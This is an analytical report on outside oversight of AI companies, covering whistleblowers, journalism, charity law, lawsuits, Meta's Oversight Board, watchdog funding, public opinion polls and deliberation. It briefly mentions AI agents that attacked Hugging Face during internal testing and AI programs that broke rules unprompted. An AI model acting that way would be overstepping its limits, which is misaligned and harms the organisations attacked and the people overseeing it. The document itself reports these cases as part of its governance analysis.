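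Document studies can track a company's promise over several years, and they can cover companies that would never let an evaluator in. An evaluator who spends three weeks at Anthropic learns nothing about DeepSeek or Mistral. But a researcher with only the published text would have had little reason to doubt Anthropic's August risk report. METR used internal data to find that the report had understated how fast AI was speeding up the company's research.

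Laws that require safety frameworks and risk summaries will give researchers more documents to compare, though companies will still write most of them. Evaluators inside a company could check some of what the documents leave unclear. Where the Belfer study's findings about that company have no recorded response, the evaluators could ask staff what they did about each one and test whether the problem is still there. Even if the company kept the details secret, the evaluators could publish how many of the problems it had fixed.

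## Case reports: employees, campaign groups, courts and independent boards

A company can ignore an evaluator's finding with few consequences unless somebody challenges the company over it. Employees, campaigners, journalists and people who sue can all do so without any official role, and "fire-alarm" oversight depends on them. Cohen and Suzor argue that even the prospect of a challenge makes powerful people more responsive. They think outsiders need to be able to organise, get information the company doesn't control, and take complaints to somebody with the independent power to act on them.

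A well-documented case can prove that one of these routes works, but not how often, because nobody hears about engineers who decide to keep quiet.

### Employees

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, was prepared to give up equity he estimated at about 85% of his family's net worth.

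Altman replied that he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the clause, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Piper then published company documents containing such terms, some signed by senior executives, including Altman. Within a week of the first article, OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their equity and released most of them from their promise not to criticise the company.

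The documents made the story hard to deny, and OpenAI needed the goodwill of the researchers it was trying to recruit. It could also fix the problem just by sending some letters. A disclosure that called for delaying a model by six months would have met much more resistance.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic is closer to that harder case. On 8 September 2026 Coxon, a researcher, wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing to build self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

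Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Coxon left Anthropic after only four months, two months before his equity would have vested. He still had equity in OpenAI, but he was attacking that company too. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, but feared that the pressure to race would lead companies to skip steps in oversight. An official who wanted to investigate would therefore have had no specific act to start with.

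Coxon's colleagues gave his warning more weight. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct. The blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes Hubinger as putting the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. This estimate is one well-informed person's belief, and it can't be checked the way a leaked contract can.

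Anthropic officially responded that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry. Four days after the resignation, Amodei published his plan for pacing and promised to let in outside evaluators. He then told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

There is little evidence that Coxon was responsible for the evaluators. Amodei gave two other reasons for the plan, the speed of recent progress and the attack on Hugging Face. In a post quoted on Manton Reece's blog under the title *Pacing the Frontier*, Altman wrote that pacing had been a primary topic of discussion at OpenAI "in recent weeks". The resignation may have affected the plan's timing and the size of its audience more than its content. Coxon had also suggested that a temporary ban on improving capabilities might be necessary, but Amodei's plan rules out halting technical progress.

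In November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasted Amodei's call with METR's finding that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as before. METR made its assessment in October, too soon after the promise to show whether Anthropic will keep it.

California's new whistleblower law would probably have done little for Coxon, because it protects staff who assess or manage serious risks, and he worked on pretraining. It would have been more useful in 2024, since it bars contracts that stop those staff from reporting a catastrophic danger. Outsiders can't yet tell whether staff trust the anonymous reporting channels that large developers must now run, or whether any report has changed a decision. From 2027, California's attorney general must publish a yearly anonymised summary of the reports the office receives, which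 will at least show how many people came forward.

### Journalists

Reporters can also get a result by asking a company about a document before publishing it. In August 2025 Jeff Horwitz of Reuters obtained Meta's internal rules for its chatbots, which the company's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved. The rules allowed a chatbot to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child.

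Meta confirmed the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman called them erroneous and inconsistent with company policy. After the article appeared, Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation and 44 attorneys general wrote to AI companies about children's safety. Later that month Meta said it was training its chatbots not to discuss romance, self-harm or eating disorders with teenagers.

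The change in Meta's rules is well documented, but the change in its chatbots' behaviour is less certain, because Reuters could read the old rules but couldn't inspect how Meta trained the new models. Outsiders can still test a public chatbot by pretending to be teenagers, which they can't do with a model that a company uses only internally.

### Campaign groups and charity law

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit, and from 2019 it ran its business through a company that the non-profit controlled. In December 2024 it proposed a new structure in which the non-profit would own shares in the business but no longer run it. OpenAI said it needed a more conventional structure to raise the enormous sums that AI development requires.

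US charities must use their assets for their stated purpose, and state attorneys general enforce this. OpenAI's non-profit was registered in Delaware and based in California, so the attorneys general of both states oversaw it. A coalition of Californian foundations and charities asked their attorney general to protect the assets. In April 2025 former OpenAI employees, law professors and AI researchers published *Not For Private Gain*, an open letter to both officials. It argued that even a fair price for the shares would not be enough, because the non-profit's purpose was to make sure that advanced AI benefits humanity, and it could not do that if it gave up control of the company building the AI.

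On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the non-profit would stay in control. It said it had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to both attorneys general. They let a revised plan go ahead that October, on conditions that included these:

- The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, the directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and not shareholders' profits.
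- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt the release of a model, and its chair cannot sit on the company's board.
- OpenAI must warn the attorneys general before major changes to how it is governed.

The third condition gives real authority to order a stop, and OpenAI can't simply cancel it. Campaigners helped obtain it from two state officials while Congress had passed no comparable law. But nearly all the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the deal took effect, so most of the overseers would be checking their own decisions. The condition also refers to releases, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face were being trained and tested internally. Just Security adds that the committee's decisions are not public.

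It is hard to say how much of this the campaigners achieved. The attorneys general were already examining the plan, and Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, was suing to stop it. The officials could have reached the same conditions without the campaigners, though the letter gave them a detailed legal argument and the support of former employees. Campaigners can't repeat this at Google, Meta or Anthropic, because none of them started as a charity.

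### Courts

A lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents and answer questions under oath. Sometimes the complaint alone brings about a change. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. They quoted months of their son's conversations with ChatGPT, which they said had encouraged him and discouraged him from turning to his family.

OpenAI acknowledged the same day that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, and about a month later it introduced parental controls. In court it denied responsibility for the death and argued that he had broken its terms of use. The family could bring the case because they had the conversations on his devices. A company harmed by someone else's rogue agent may have much less evidence to bring to court.

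State attorneys general can sue on behalf of many people. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October, as Tech Policy Press reported. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry.

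These are only allegations, but a similar case has already succeeded. New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023 over children's safety on its platforms, and Just Security reports that a court found that Meta broke the state's law on unfair business practices. The judgment took about two years. An AI company could replace its model many times in that time, so a court order may affect the design of later models more than the model that did the harm.

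Courts can also work against safety measures. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, sets out their argument:

1. Amodei called for the industry to slow down together.
2. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed on the same day.
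3. Rivals who agree to improve their products more slowly than competition would make them are restraining trade.
4. Subscribers therefore get less for their money.

The plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down on its own, and that companies may ask the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. They object to private agreements that replace each company's own responsibility, which they call a "shortcut". Their lawyer, Nick Rowley, argues that leaving safety to such agreements could get everyone killed.

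The second step is probably the weak point. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the US Supreme Court held that plaintiffs need facts suggesting an actual agreement, and that similar behaviour by rivals isn't enough. Praising a competitor's essay falls well short of promising to delay a model. The lawsuit also relies on the July statement by AI company employees, but that statement was addressed to the government, and US law gives companies wide freedom to lobby together.

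The threat would be more serious if the companies signed an agreement on a speed limit, because that would give future plaintiffs the evidence that may be missing now. Huamani reports that Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks. Altman saw no need to wait for an exemption before starting work. Hawley told a Senate hearing that "there is no world" in which he would grant the companies one. Without an exemption, company lawyers have a good reason to stop their companies from discussing pace with rivals at all, even when a judge would have allowed it. Letting in outside evaluators carries less legal risk, because each company can do it alone.

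### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board is the best-known experiment with a private overseer. It has heard cases since 2020 and reviews Meta's decisions about posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. A user who has lost an appeal within Meta can take the case to the board. The board picks a small number of cases, publishes the reasons for its decisions, and can order Meta to restore or remove a post. It can also recommend changes to Meta's rules. Meta must respond publicly to these recommendations but can reject them.

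Meta put $130 million into an independent trust for the board in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022. The trust is irrevocable, so Meta can't demand the money back after a decision it dislikes. But Meta remains the only funder and could decline to pay more when the money runs low. Meta also chose many of the first members, although the board now recruits its own.

Meta has largely obeyed the Oversight Board's decisions on individual posts. For example, when Meta removed a video in which Taiwanese authorities warned people about scams, the board overruled it and Meta reversed its decision. According to *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026), the board has issued more than 200 decisions and 300 recommendations, and by the board's own count, Meta has adopted about 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part. Yoshino and Lemos are both members of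 the board.

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, gave the Wall Street Journal documents about "cross-check", a system that shielded millions of prominent users from normal enforcement. Facebook had told its Oversight Board that the system affected only a small number of decisions. The board complained publicly that the company had not been fully forthcoming, and Facebook then asked it to review the system. The board made 32 recommendations in December 2022, and Meta accepted 26 of them at least partly. It refused to add labels that would have shown the public which politicians' and businesses' accounts received the protection.

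The board got results in this case, but only after an employee and a newspaper had told it what to look for. It had even less influence in January 2025, when Meta ended its US fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful speech. Meta must follow the board's rulings on individual posts, but it can change its content rules without the board's consent. The board later criticised Meta for announcing the January changes hastily and outside its usual procedure.

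### Should AI companies have such a board?

Yoshino and Lemos think AI companies should have independent oversight boards. They argue that laws are slow and that restraining a powerful private company is much the same problem whether it runs a social network or trains AI. They want boards to have members with fixed terms whom the company can't dismiss at will, funding it can't take back, published reasons, and a clear division between binding decisions and advice. The standard a board applies should come from outside the company's day-to-day control, such as the international human rights law that Meta's board uses.

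A board with the capacity of Meta's, which decides about three cases a month, could look at every important AI release. The common objection that Meta's board covers only a tiny share of what people post applies less to AI, because frontier developers make far fewer major decisions. An AI board would have to work faster, though, since a standard case at Meta's board can take up to 90 days and leading laboratories release new models about every two months.

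A bigger difference is that a board overseeing AI could see less. Anyone can read a disputed post, and the user who wrote it has a reason to appeal, but nobody outside a developer can appeal against an unreleased model's access to company servers. The board would need embedded evaluators, or employees who can contact it directly, to bring it such cases. It would also find little guidance in human rights law on how much testing is enough before a training run.

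Restoring a video costs Meta almost nothing, and the company has kept the expensive decisions for itself. An AI board would matter most when it halted a model worth billions, which is also when the company would most regret having created the board. Meta's record of following its board's rulings on posts is therefore weak evidence that an AI company would comply.

Two AI companies already have bodies with power over larger decisions, though neither body explains its decisions in public as Meta's board does.

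| | Meta's Oversight Board | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest power | Orders Meta to restore or remove a post | Halts a model's release | Elects a majority of the company's board |
| What the public sees | Reasoned decisions and Meta's replies | Decisions are not public | Very little of its work |
| Financial tie to the company | Meta is the only funder | The foundation's wealth is mostly OpenAI shares | Trustees may not directly own company stock |

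In July, Yoshino and Lemos criticised Anthropic's trust because its governing agreement was not public, its trustees served one-year terms, and shareholders could override it in ways few outsiders understood. Anthropic's October filing to sell shares explained more about the structure. Fortune reported that the trust's power has no end date but can be amended, and that the founders control 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else.

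A useful AI board would combine the committee's power to stop a release with the openness of Meta's board. It could also serve as the independent body that the contract proposed by Rosenbacke and colleagues needs to hear final appeals over a stop. A small board is better suited to hearing appeals than to supervising a company's daily work, provided somebody else supplies the evidence.

### Who pays the watchdogs

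Watchdogs that are independent of AI companies often depend on a few rich donors. The Future of Life Institute, which grades AI companies, got most of its wealth from a single cryptocurrency gift in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. Coefficient Giving, one of the largest funders of AI safety work, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Such ties don't make a group's findings wrong, but they give companies an easy reply to criticism. Several watchdogs could also close at once if one donor stopped giving.

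News organisations have their own conflicts of interest. Vox Media agreed to license its articles to OpenAI in May 2024, less than two weeks after Vox broke the story about OpenAI's exit agreements. Vox's reporters were still able to publish that damaging story while the two companies were presumably negotiating. Reporters also rely on AI companies for interviews and early access to models, and readers rarely learn what a reporter left out to keep that access.

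Legal pressure can be harder for a small group to bear. NBC News reported that in 2025, while defending itself against Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI sent subpoenas to at least seven non-profits that had criticised it. One was Encode, a small group that had supported Musk's attempt to block OpenAI's restructuring and campaigned for California's SB 53. OpenAI demanded Encode's communications about Musk and the bill. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company wanted to know who was funding its critics and whether they were coordinating with Musk. Encode said Musk had no part in its work.

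OpenAI could reasonably ask whether Musk funded the groups, since he runs a competitor. It's harder to see why the case required private messages about a safety bill. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that the subpoenas didn't "seem great". Even a group with nothing to hide has to pay a lawyer to answer a subpoena, and may hesitate to join the next campaign.

Just Security suggests an industry-wide fund, so that no overseer depends on a single company. If payments were compulsory, a developer couldn't punish a critic by withholding money. Someone would still have to decide which critics to support, and a committee of industry representatives would tend to prefer polite ones. Ayres and Braithwaite discussed giving citizens vouchers to fund a group of their choice. This would take the decision away from the industry, but it would favour groups that are good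 at publicity over those with the technical skill to read a training log.

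## Surveys and deliberation experiments: what the public wants from oversight

Vouchers for watchdogs would work only if citizens cared who checks AI companies. When asked, large majorities of Americans say they want outside checks. They agree less about who should do the checking and what to give up for it, and few name AI as a top political issue.

### Support for outside checks

Quinnipiac University polled 1,202 American adults in late September 2026. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reports that 86% supported requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it. The margin of error was 3.5 points (Claims Journal, *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds*, 2026).

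Many respondents probably saw a slowdown as a benefit rather than the drawback implied by the words "even if". In the same poll, 47% wanted American companies to slow down and another 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. The question also didn't specify who would write the standards or how long a delay might last.

Other polls have had similar results. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes an October poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

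In 2025 Gallup polled Americans with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt. According to a memo from Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group that favours regulation, 80% wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 72% wanted independent experts to test AI products. But Gallup didn't ask which rules people wanted to keep, so the 80% could include both people worried about stolen bank details and people worried about runaway AI agents.

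### Whom people trust

Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification organisations (IVOs), interviewed 2,036 people in August and September 2025. It asked how much they trusted various groups "to ensure that AI is developed with proper guardrails". The table combines those answers, published in *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (2025), with spring 2026 results from Fathom's *AI Governance*.

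| Share who trust them | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent experts | 56% | 71% |
| Technology companies | 50% | 61% |
| Federal agencies | 42% | 51% |
| Elected officials in Washington | 35% | 37% |

Independent experts came first both times, but in 2025 they were only six points ahead of the companies they would be checking. The 2025 survey's wording also helped them by describing them as including people "from groups representing the public interest". A respondent could like that description and still distrust the actual evaluators, some of whom have close ties to AI companies.

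Fathom's *Independent Verification Organizations (IVOs)* reports that 67% of Americans had a positive impression of IVOs and 17% a negative one. Kalkar and colleagues cite this result and Fathom's finding that 70% considered IVOs "an important first step". If respondents heard Fathom's usual description of IVOs as independent and expert-led, they had little to object to. A harder test would be to tell them that an AI company might choose and pay its own verifier, or gain protection from lawsuits by passing verification.

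Trust in companies also depends on how the pollster describes them. Only 24% of Quinnipiac's respondents had some or a lot of trust in "the leaders of AI companies", far fewer than trusted "technology companies" in either Fathom survey. The first phrase probably makes people think of a few famous billionaires, while the second makes them think of products they use every day.

People can want government to oversee AI even when they have little trust in it. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a survey of 1,690 people in June, reports that 80% would let the federal government block the release of a system found to pose a risk. When officials and companies disagree over safety, 49% would give the government the final say and 16% the companies. The other 35% weren't sure, which is reasonable because the question gave no details of the dispute.

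### How the alternatives change the answer

The AI Policy Institute is a think tank that wants public concern about AI to lead to regulation. In June 2026 it gave 1,007 likely voters a series of choices between two policies. Its report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), found that support for oversight ranged from 59% to 78% depending on the question. Support for a temporary ban on more powerful AI varied far more. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for a pause in 2023, found majority support for one in its own survey (Future of Life Institute, 2025).

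| Poll | What people were choosing between | Support for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | A temporary ban or no regulation | 63% |
| AI Policy Institute | The same ban or mandatory safety standards | 21% |
| Future of Life Institute | Whether to support an immediate pause until safety is proven | Just under two-thirds |
| Quinnipiac | Four options, including stopping and slowing down | 30% |

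The results could be cited truthfully to support either the claim that most Americans want to stop AI or the claim that most don't. The institute's own interpretation, that voters were rejecting an absence of rules more than asking for a ban, fits the results well. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) similarly found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

The institute recruited respondents from online panels that people choose to join. It weighted the answers to match the electorate, but weighting can't correct for every way these volunteers differ from other voters. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses a randomly sampled panel and repeats its main questions over time, which makes changes in opinion easier to detect.

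Competition with China divides people more than safety standards do. Swartz (2026) reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that a majority of 2,702 registered voters surveyed in April preferred stricter regulation, even when told that the United States might lose its lead as a result. But in the Gallup poll, 79% thought it important for the country to have more advanced AI than other countries.

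Fathom found 83% support for slowing the development of artificial general intelligence until people understood the risks better, when asked about on its own. When people had to choose between international coordination and the United States keeping full control of its AI, coordination led by only 49% to 41%. In a May Fox News poll, reported in *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation* (2026), six in ten Democrats favoured coordinating with other countries and six in ten Republicans favoured acting independently. An American president who wanted to negotiate a slowdown with China would therefore have much less public support than the 83% suggests.

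These polls also leave out most of the people AI could affect. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population.

### AI in the 2026 midterms

People can worry about an issue without basing their vote on it. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters, taken in May and June, in which 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct but only 6% ranked AI among their top two issues. The title's "don't care" may be too harsh, since people who see no candidate or party with a plan to prevent a disaster may vote on an issue they think their vote can affect.

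PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) surveyed about 80,000 voters in November's midterm elections. About four in ten thought the economy was the country's most important issue, and about three in ten chose the state of democracy, according to a separate PBS News article. The remaining voters, roughly three in ten, were split among all other issues, including AI, immigration and health care.

In exit polls, however, AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, and large majorities opposed having one built nearby, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). The two polls don't conflict, because a voter can name several major factors but only one top issue. Most Republicans also opposed a local data centre, but they still mostly voted Republican.

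People may vote against a data centre simply because they dislike higher electricity bills, rather than because they want oversight of what happens inside AI companies. Some evidence suggests that rules matter to them too. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 57% chose to ban local data centres when the alternative was data centres without AI rules, but only 38% did when the alternative came with safety requirements and help for workers. The second alternative offered several things at once, so it is unclear which of them reduced support for a ban.

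After the election, Transformer wrote that AI didn't seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The new Congress can fairly claim public support for regulating AI, but the election didn't show which bill voters wanted.

### How deliberation works

In a poll, people answer within seconds, often about something they have never had to think through. Deliberation gives a cross-section of the public time to learn and argue first. A typical exercise has five steps:

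1. **Selection.** Organisers invite people at random, then choose among those who accept so that the group resembles the population in age, sex, education, region and sometimes opinion.
2. **First questionnaire.** Participants record their views before they learn anything new.
3. **Briefing.** They read material that people on different sides have checked for balance, and question experts who disagree.
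4. **Discussion.** They talk in small groups with a moderator who stops anyone from dominating.
5. **Result.** In a citizens' assembly they write and vote on recommendations. In a deliberative poll they answer the first questionnaire again.

The news may also change people's minds in the meantime, so a careful study gives both questionnaires to a control group that doesn't deliberate. If P₁ and P₂ are the shares of participants who support a policy before and after, and C₁ and C₂ are the same shares in the control group, then

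effect of deliberation = (P₂ − P₁) − (C₂ − C₁)

Suppose that after a widely reported AI incident during a deliberation experiment, support for mandatory outside audits rises from 60% to 72% among participants and from 60% to 64% in the control group. The deliberation then accounts for eight of the 12 points.

The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation (2025) uses a cheaper method, between a poll and a deliberation, in which it briefs respondents before asking what they think. Respondents read, for example, that some AI programs had broken regulations without anyone telling them to, or had unintentionally treated some groups unfairly. After the latest survey, of 1,202 adults in summer 2025, the program's director, Steven Kull, concluded that the public is wary of government regulation but warier of unconstrained AI. Respondents learn more than in an ordinary poll, but they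 can't question the briefing or hear from someone whose job is at stake.

### Public input at AI companies

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans what rules a chatbot should follow. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own but can't reply to one another. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. Researchers turned the statements with broad support into a "public constitution" and trained a small experimental model on it.

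About half of the public's principles overlapped with those Anthropic already used. The model trained on the public's principles did as well on tests of knowledge and mathematics as one trained on Anthropic's own, and it showed less social bias. In March 2024 Anthropic added one principle from the exercise, on respecting disability rights, to the constitution of its Claude 3 models. In January 2026 it published a much longer constitution, written mainly by its own staff.

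The experiment showed that public input can shape a model without making it less capable. But participants never discussed anything together, and Anthropic decided how to merge and reword their statements. Adding one principle was also a small change compared with the company's decisions about what to build and how fast.

In 2023, OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to test democratic ways of deciding how AI should behave, though it had said beforehand that the results would not be binding. It announced a new team to continue the work in January 2024, and in 2025 it asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge how its models should respond in difficult cases. It compared their views with its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. Where the two differed, it changed some passages and postponed or rejected other changes. This is a clear case of public input altering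 a company's rules, though OpenAI chose the questions and decided which answers to accept.

In October 2023 Meta used a deliberative forum on chatbots, run by Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, to consult 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Majorities in each country accepted chatbots that behave like humans or use past conversations, as long as users know about it. Meta said it would draw on the results but didn't promise to follow them. The forum gave the public no say over the internal chatbot rules that Reuters exposed in 2025.

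In late 2025 the Stanford lab held a similar forum on AI agents for several companies, including Meta, with participants in the United States and India. Participants were more comfortable with agents doing low-risk tasks than handling medical or financial matters. The companies were not required to act on the results.

### An AI mediator and a citizens' panel

Google DeepMind researchers tested whether AI could make deliberation faster. Their study, published in *Science* in October 2024, involved more than 5,700 people in Britain, most of them in small groups discussing questions such as whether to lower the voting age. Each group went through these steps:

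1. Every member wrote down an opinion privately.
2. A language model drafted many possible group statements. A second model predicted how each member would rank them, and the system picked the statement with the best overall ranking.
3. Members criticised the statement in writing.
4. The model revised it, and members voted on the new versions.

Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Participants' views also moved closer together by about eight percentage points on average. The effect also appeared in a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people whom an outside organisation had recruited to resemble the British population.

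No government decision depended on the outcome. The tool could help a large public panel find common ground in hours instead of weeks, but it doesn't check whether what people agree on is true, and members never talk to each other directly. A panel judging AI companies would also need to know who trained the mediator, because a developer's own model could tone down criticism without members noticing.

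Belgium held a more traditional panel on AI in early 2024, while it chaired the Council of the European Union. Sixty randomly selected residents met over three weekends and gave politicians their recommendations on Europe's approach to AI. But the panel came too late to influence the most important law, the EU AI Act, because negotiators had agreed on its main content in December 2023.

The EU's later code of practice for general-purpose AI had far more participants, and it affected what companies have to do. More than 1,000 stakeholders took part, according to a European Commission official quoted in ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). But stakeholders are people and organisations with an interest in the subject, including the developers. A well-funded company can send lawyers to every meeting, while a parent worried about chatbots probably won't hear about it.

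### Participation without power

An essay on the OECD's AI policy website, *To be truly participative, stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle*, describes a review of 80 projects that involved the public or affected groups in AI. The vast majority consulted particular communities on narrow details of how to implement a system, rather than letting them decide whether to build it. Most of the involvement came during design and data collection. After launch, control generally returned to whoever had built or commissioned the system.

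The essay relates this to the "ladder of citizen participation", which the urban planner Sherry Arnstein published in 1969. Its eight rungs run from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. On the middle rungs, which Arnstein called tokenism, officials inform or consult people but keep the power to decide. Most participatory AI projects remain on those rungs, and the company exercises do too. OpenAI's 2025 consultation is arguably the strongest of them because it led to documented changes, but OpenAI still kept the power to decide.

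Consultation can be useful even when participants have no control over the organisation. A hospital that asks nurses about the layout of an AI tool, for example, may get a better tool. Consultation does harm when an organisation uses a narrow exercise to claim public approval for a much larger decision. Critics call this "participation washing". The essay suggests that organisations state whether they are asking for advice or sharing binding authority, which would make claims of public approval easier to check.

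The essay's New York University team is trying to go further in Malawi, where community councils are meant to oversee the data, model updates and deployment of a voice-based system for reporting crises. The experiment is at an early stage, but travel, translation and payments to participants already cost more than a typical AI project's development budget. According to the essay, councils may also be too slow in an emergency.

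### Can a small panel speak for the public?

Random invitations don't produce a perfectly random panel, because most people decline. In 2019 the organisers of Britain's climate assembly sent 30,000 invitations, received fewer than 2,000 replies and chose 110 members from them. They could match the panel to the country on age, education and concern about climate change, but not on willingness to give up several weekends. Paying members and covering childcare reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

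A panel's size also limits how well it represents the public. Even a random panel of 100 has a margin of error of about ten points, so a vote of 55 to 45 doesn't show that most of the country would agree. A random panel of 50 has a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of including nobody from a group that makes up 2% of the population. Organisers can reserve places for such groups or take evidence from them.

Ireland offers some reassurance that a citizens' assembly can reflect public opinion. In 2017 an assembly of 99 members and a chair considered the country's near-total ban on abortion, and 64% voted to allow abortion without restriction as to reasons. In a referendum the following year, 66% of voters chose to repeal the ban, though the two votes were on different questions.

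France's climate convention shows that a government can set aside the results of public deliberation. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the 150 members' proposals "without filter", but the government later weakened or dropped many of them. The members had worked for months and had no means of holding Macron to his promise.

The public's lack of technical knowledge is a weaker objection to public oversight when the question is mainly about values, as the Cambridge review board on DNA research showed in 1976. Americans seem to want both science and values to be considered. In a survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), they thought 57% of the focus in public policy debates should be on science and 42% on the public's values.

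### What changes when people deliberate

Opinions can shift a great deal once people hear the arguments. In deliberative polls that Texas electricity companies held between 1996 and 1998, the share of customers willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from 52% to 84%. The companies then invested in wind power. The customers were weighing a cost they could understand, on a subject they hadn't thought much about.

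Polls and deliberations on AI have mostly covered different questions. Pollsters ask whether AI should slow down and who should regulate it. Companies have held forums on how a chatbot should behave, and participants have usually given conditional answers, such as allowing human-like chatbots if users know what they are talking to. These forums didn't cover a race to superintelligence, so their results don't show that deliberation makes people more relaxed about AI.

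We therefore don't know whether Quinnipiac's 86% would hold after a weekend of discussion. In Fathom's polling, 86% still considered verification important "even if it slows innovation", but support for coordination was much lower when American control was at stake, which suggests where Quinnipiac's majority might shrink. A deliberative poll could test this by giving people evidence about China's progress, the reliability of safety tests and the likely length of a delay. It could also ask people who want a pause what condition would end it, which ordinary polls seldom do.

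### Decisions for a standing citizens' body

A permanent body could avoid some of the delay of recruiting and briefing a new panel for each question. The parliament of Belgium's German-speaking community has had one since 2019. A citizens' council chooses topics, randomly selected assemblies make recommendations, and politicians have to respond to them. The region has fewer than 80,000 inhabitants, and running such a body for a large country would be harder. But a duty to respond would work in a country of any size.

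The most useful division of labour in AI oversight would be for citizens to answer the questions that depend on what people value and for specialists to answer those that depend on how a model works.

| Decision | Citizens' part | Specialists' part |
|---|---|---|
| How much risk to accept | Decide which benefits would justify which risks | Estimate the risks and explain how uncertain they are |
| What to investigate first | Rank harms, such as cyberattacks or dangerous advice to teenagers | Advise on which investigations are likely to find something |
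| How fast capabilities may grow | Weigh delay against earlier benefits | Choose a measure that developers can't easily game |
| What to publish | Say what the public needs to know | Remove details that would help an attacker |
| Whether a safety test is sound | Ask questions about conflicts of interest | Judge the method and the result |
| Whether to stop a model in an emergency | Review the decision afterwards | Act at once, under rules set beforehand |

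The first row is hard for a panel to decide because specialists disagree about how likely a disaster is. A panel might accept a one-in-a-million chance of disaster from a model that speeds up medical research and reject a one-in-a-hundred chance, but it can't settle by voting which figure is closer to the truth. It could still decide who should bear the burden of proof, for instance by requiring a developer to show that a risk is low before training continues.

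Setting policy in advance would also help a citizens' body keep up with new models. A body that met four times a year couldn't review each one, but it could set the rules that a supervisor applies to all of them. It would need its own advisers and the right to see evaluators' findings, because if it relied on developers for briefings, it would hear mainly what they wanted it to know.

The public may not insist on a citizens' body. In Fathom's 2026 survey, 90% considered children's safety very important for a good future with AI, but only 43% said the same of community input into AI decisions. Respondents preferred shared decision-making to leaving decisions to companies by 53% to 35%, but that majority is much smaller than the one supporting safety standards. Politicians could probably ignore a citizens' body's advice without losing many votes unless the law required them to respond to it.
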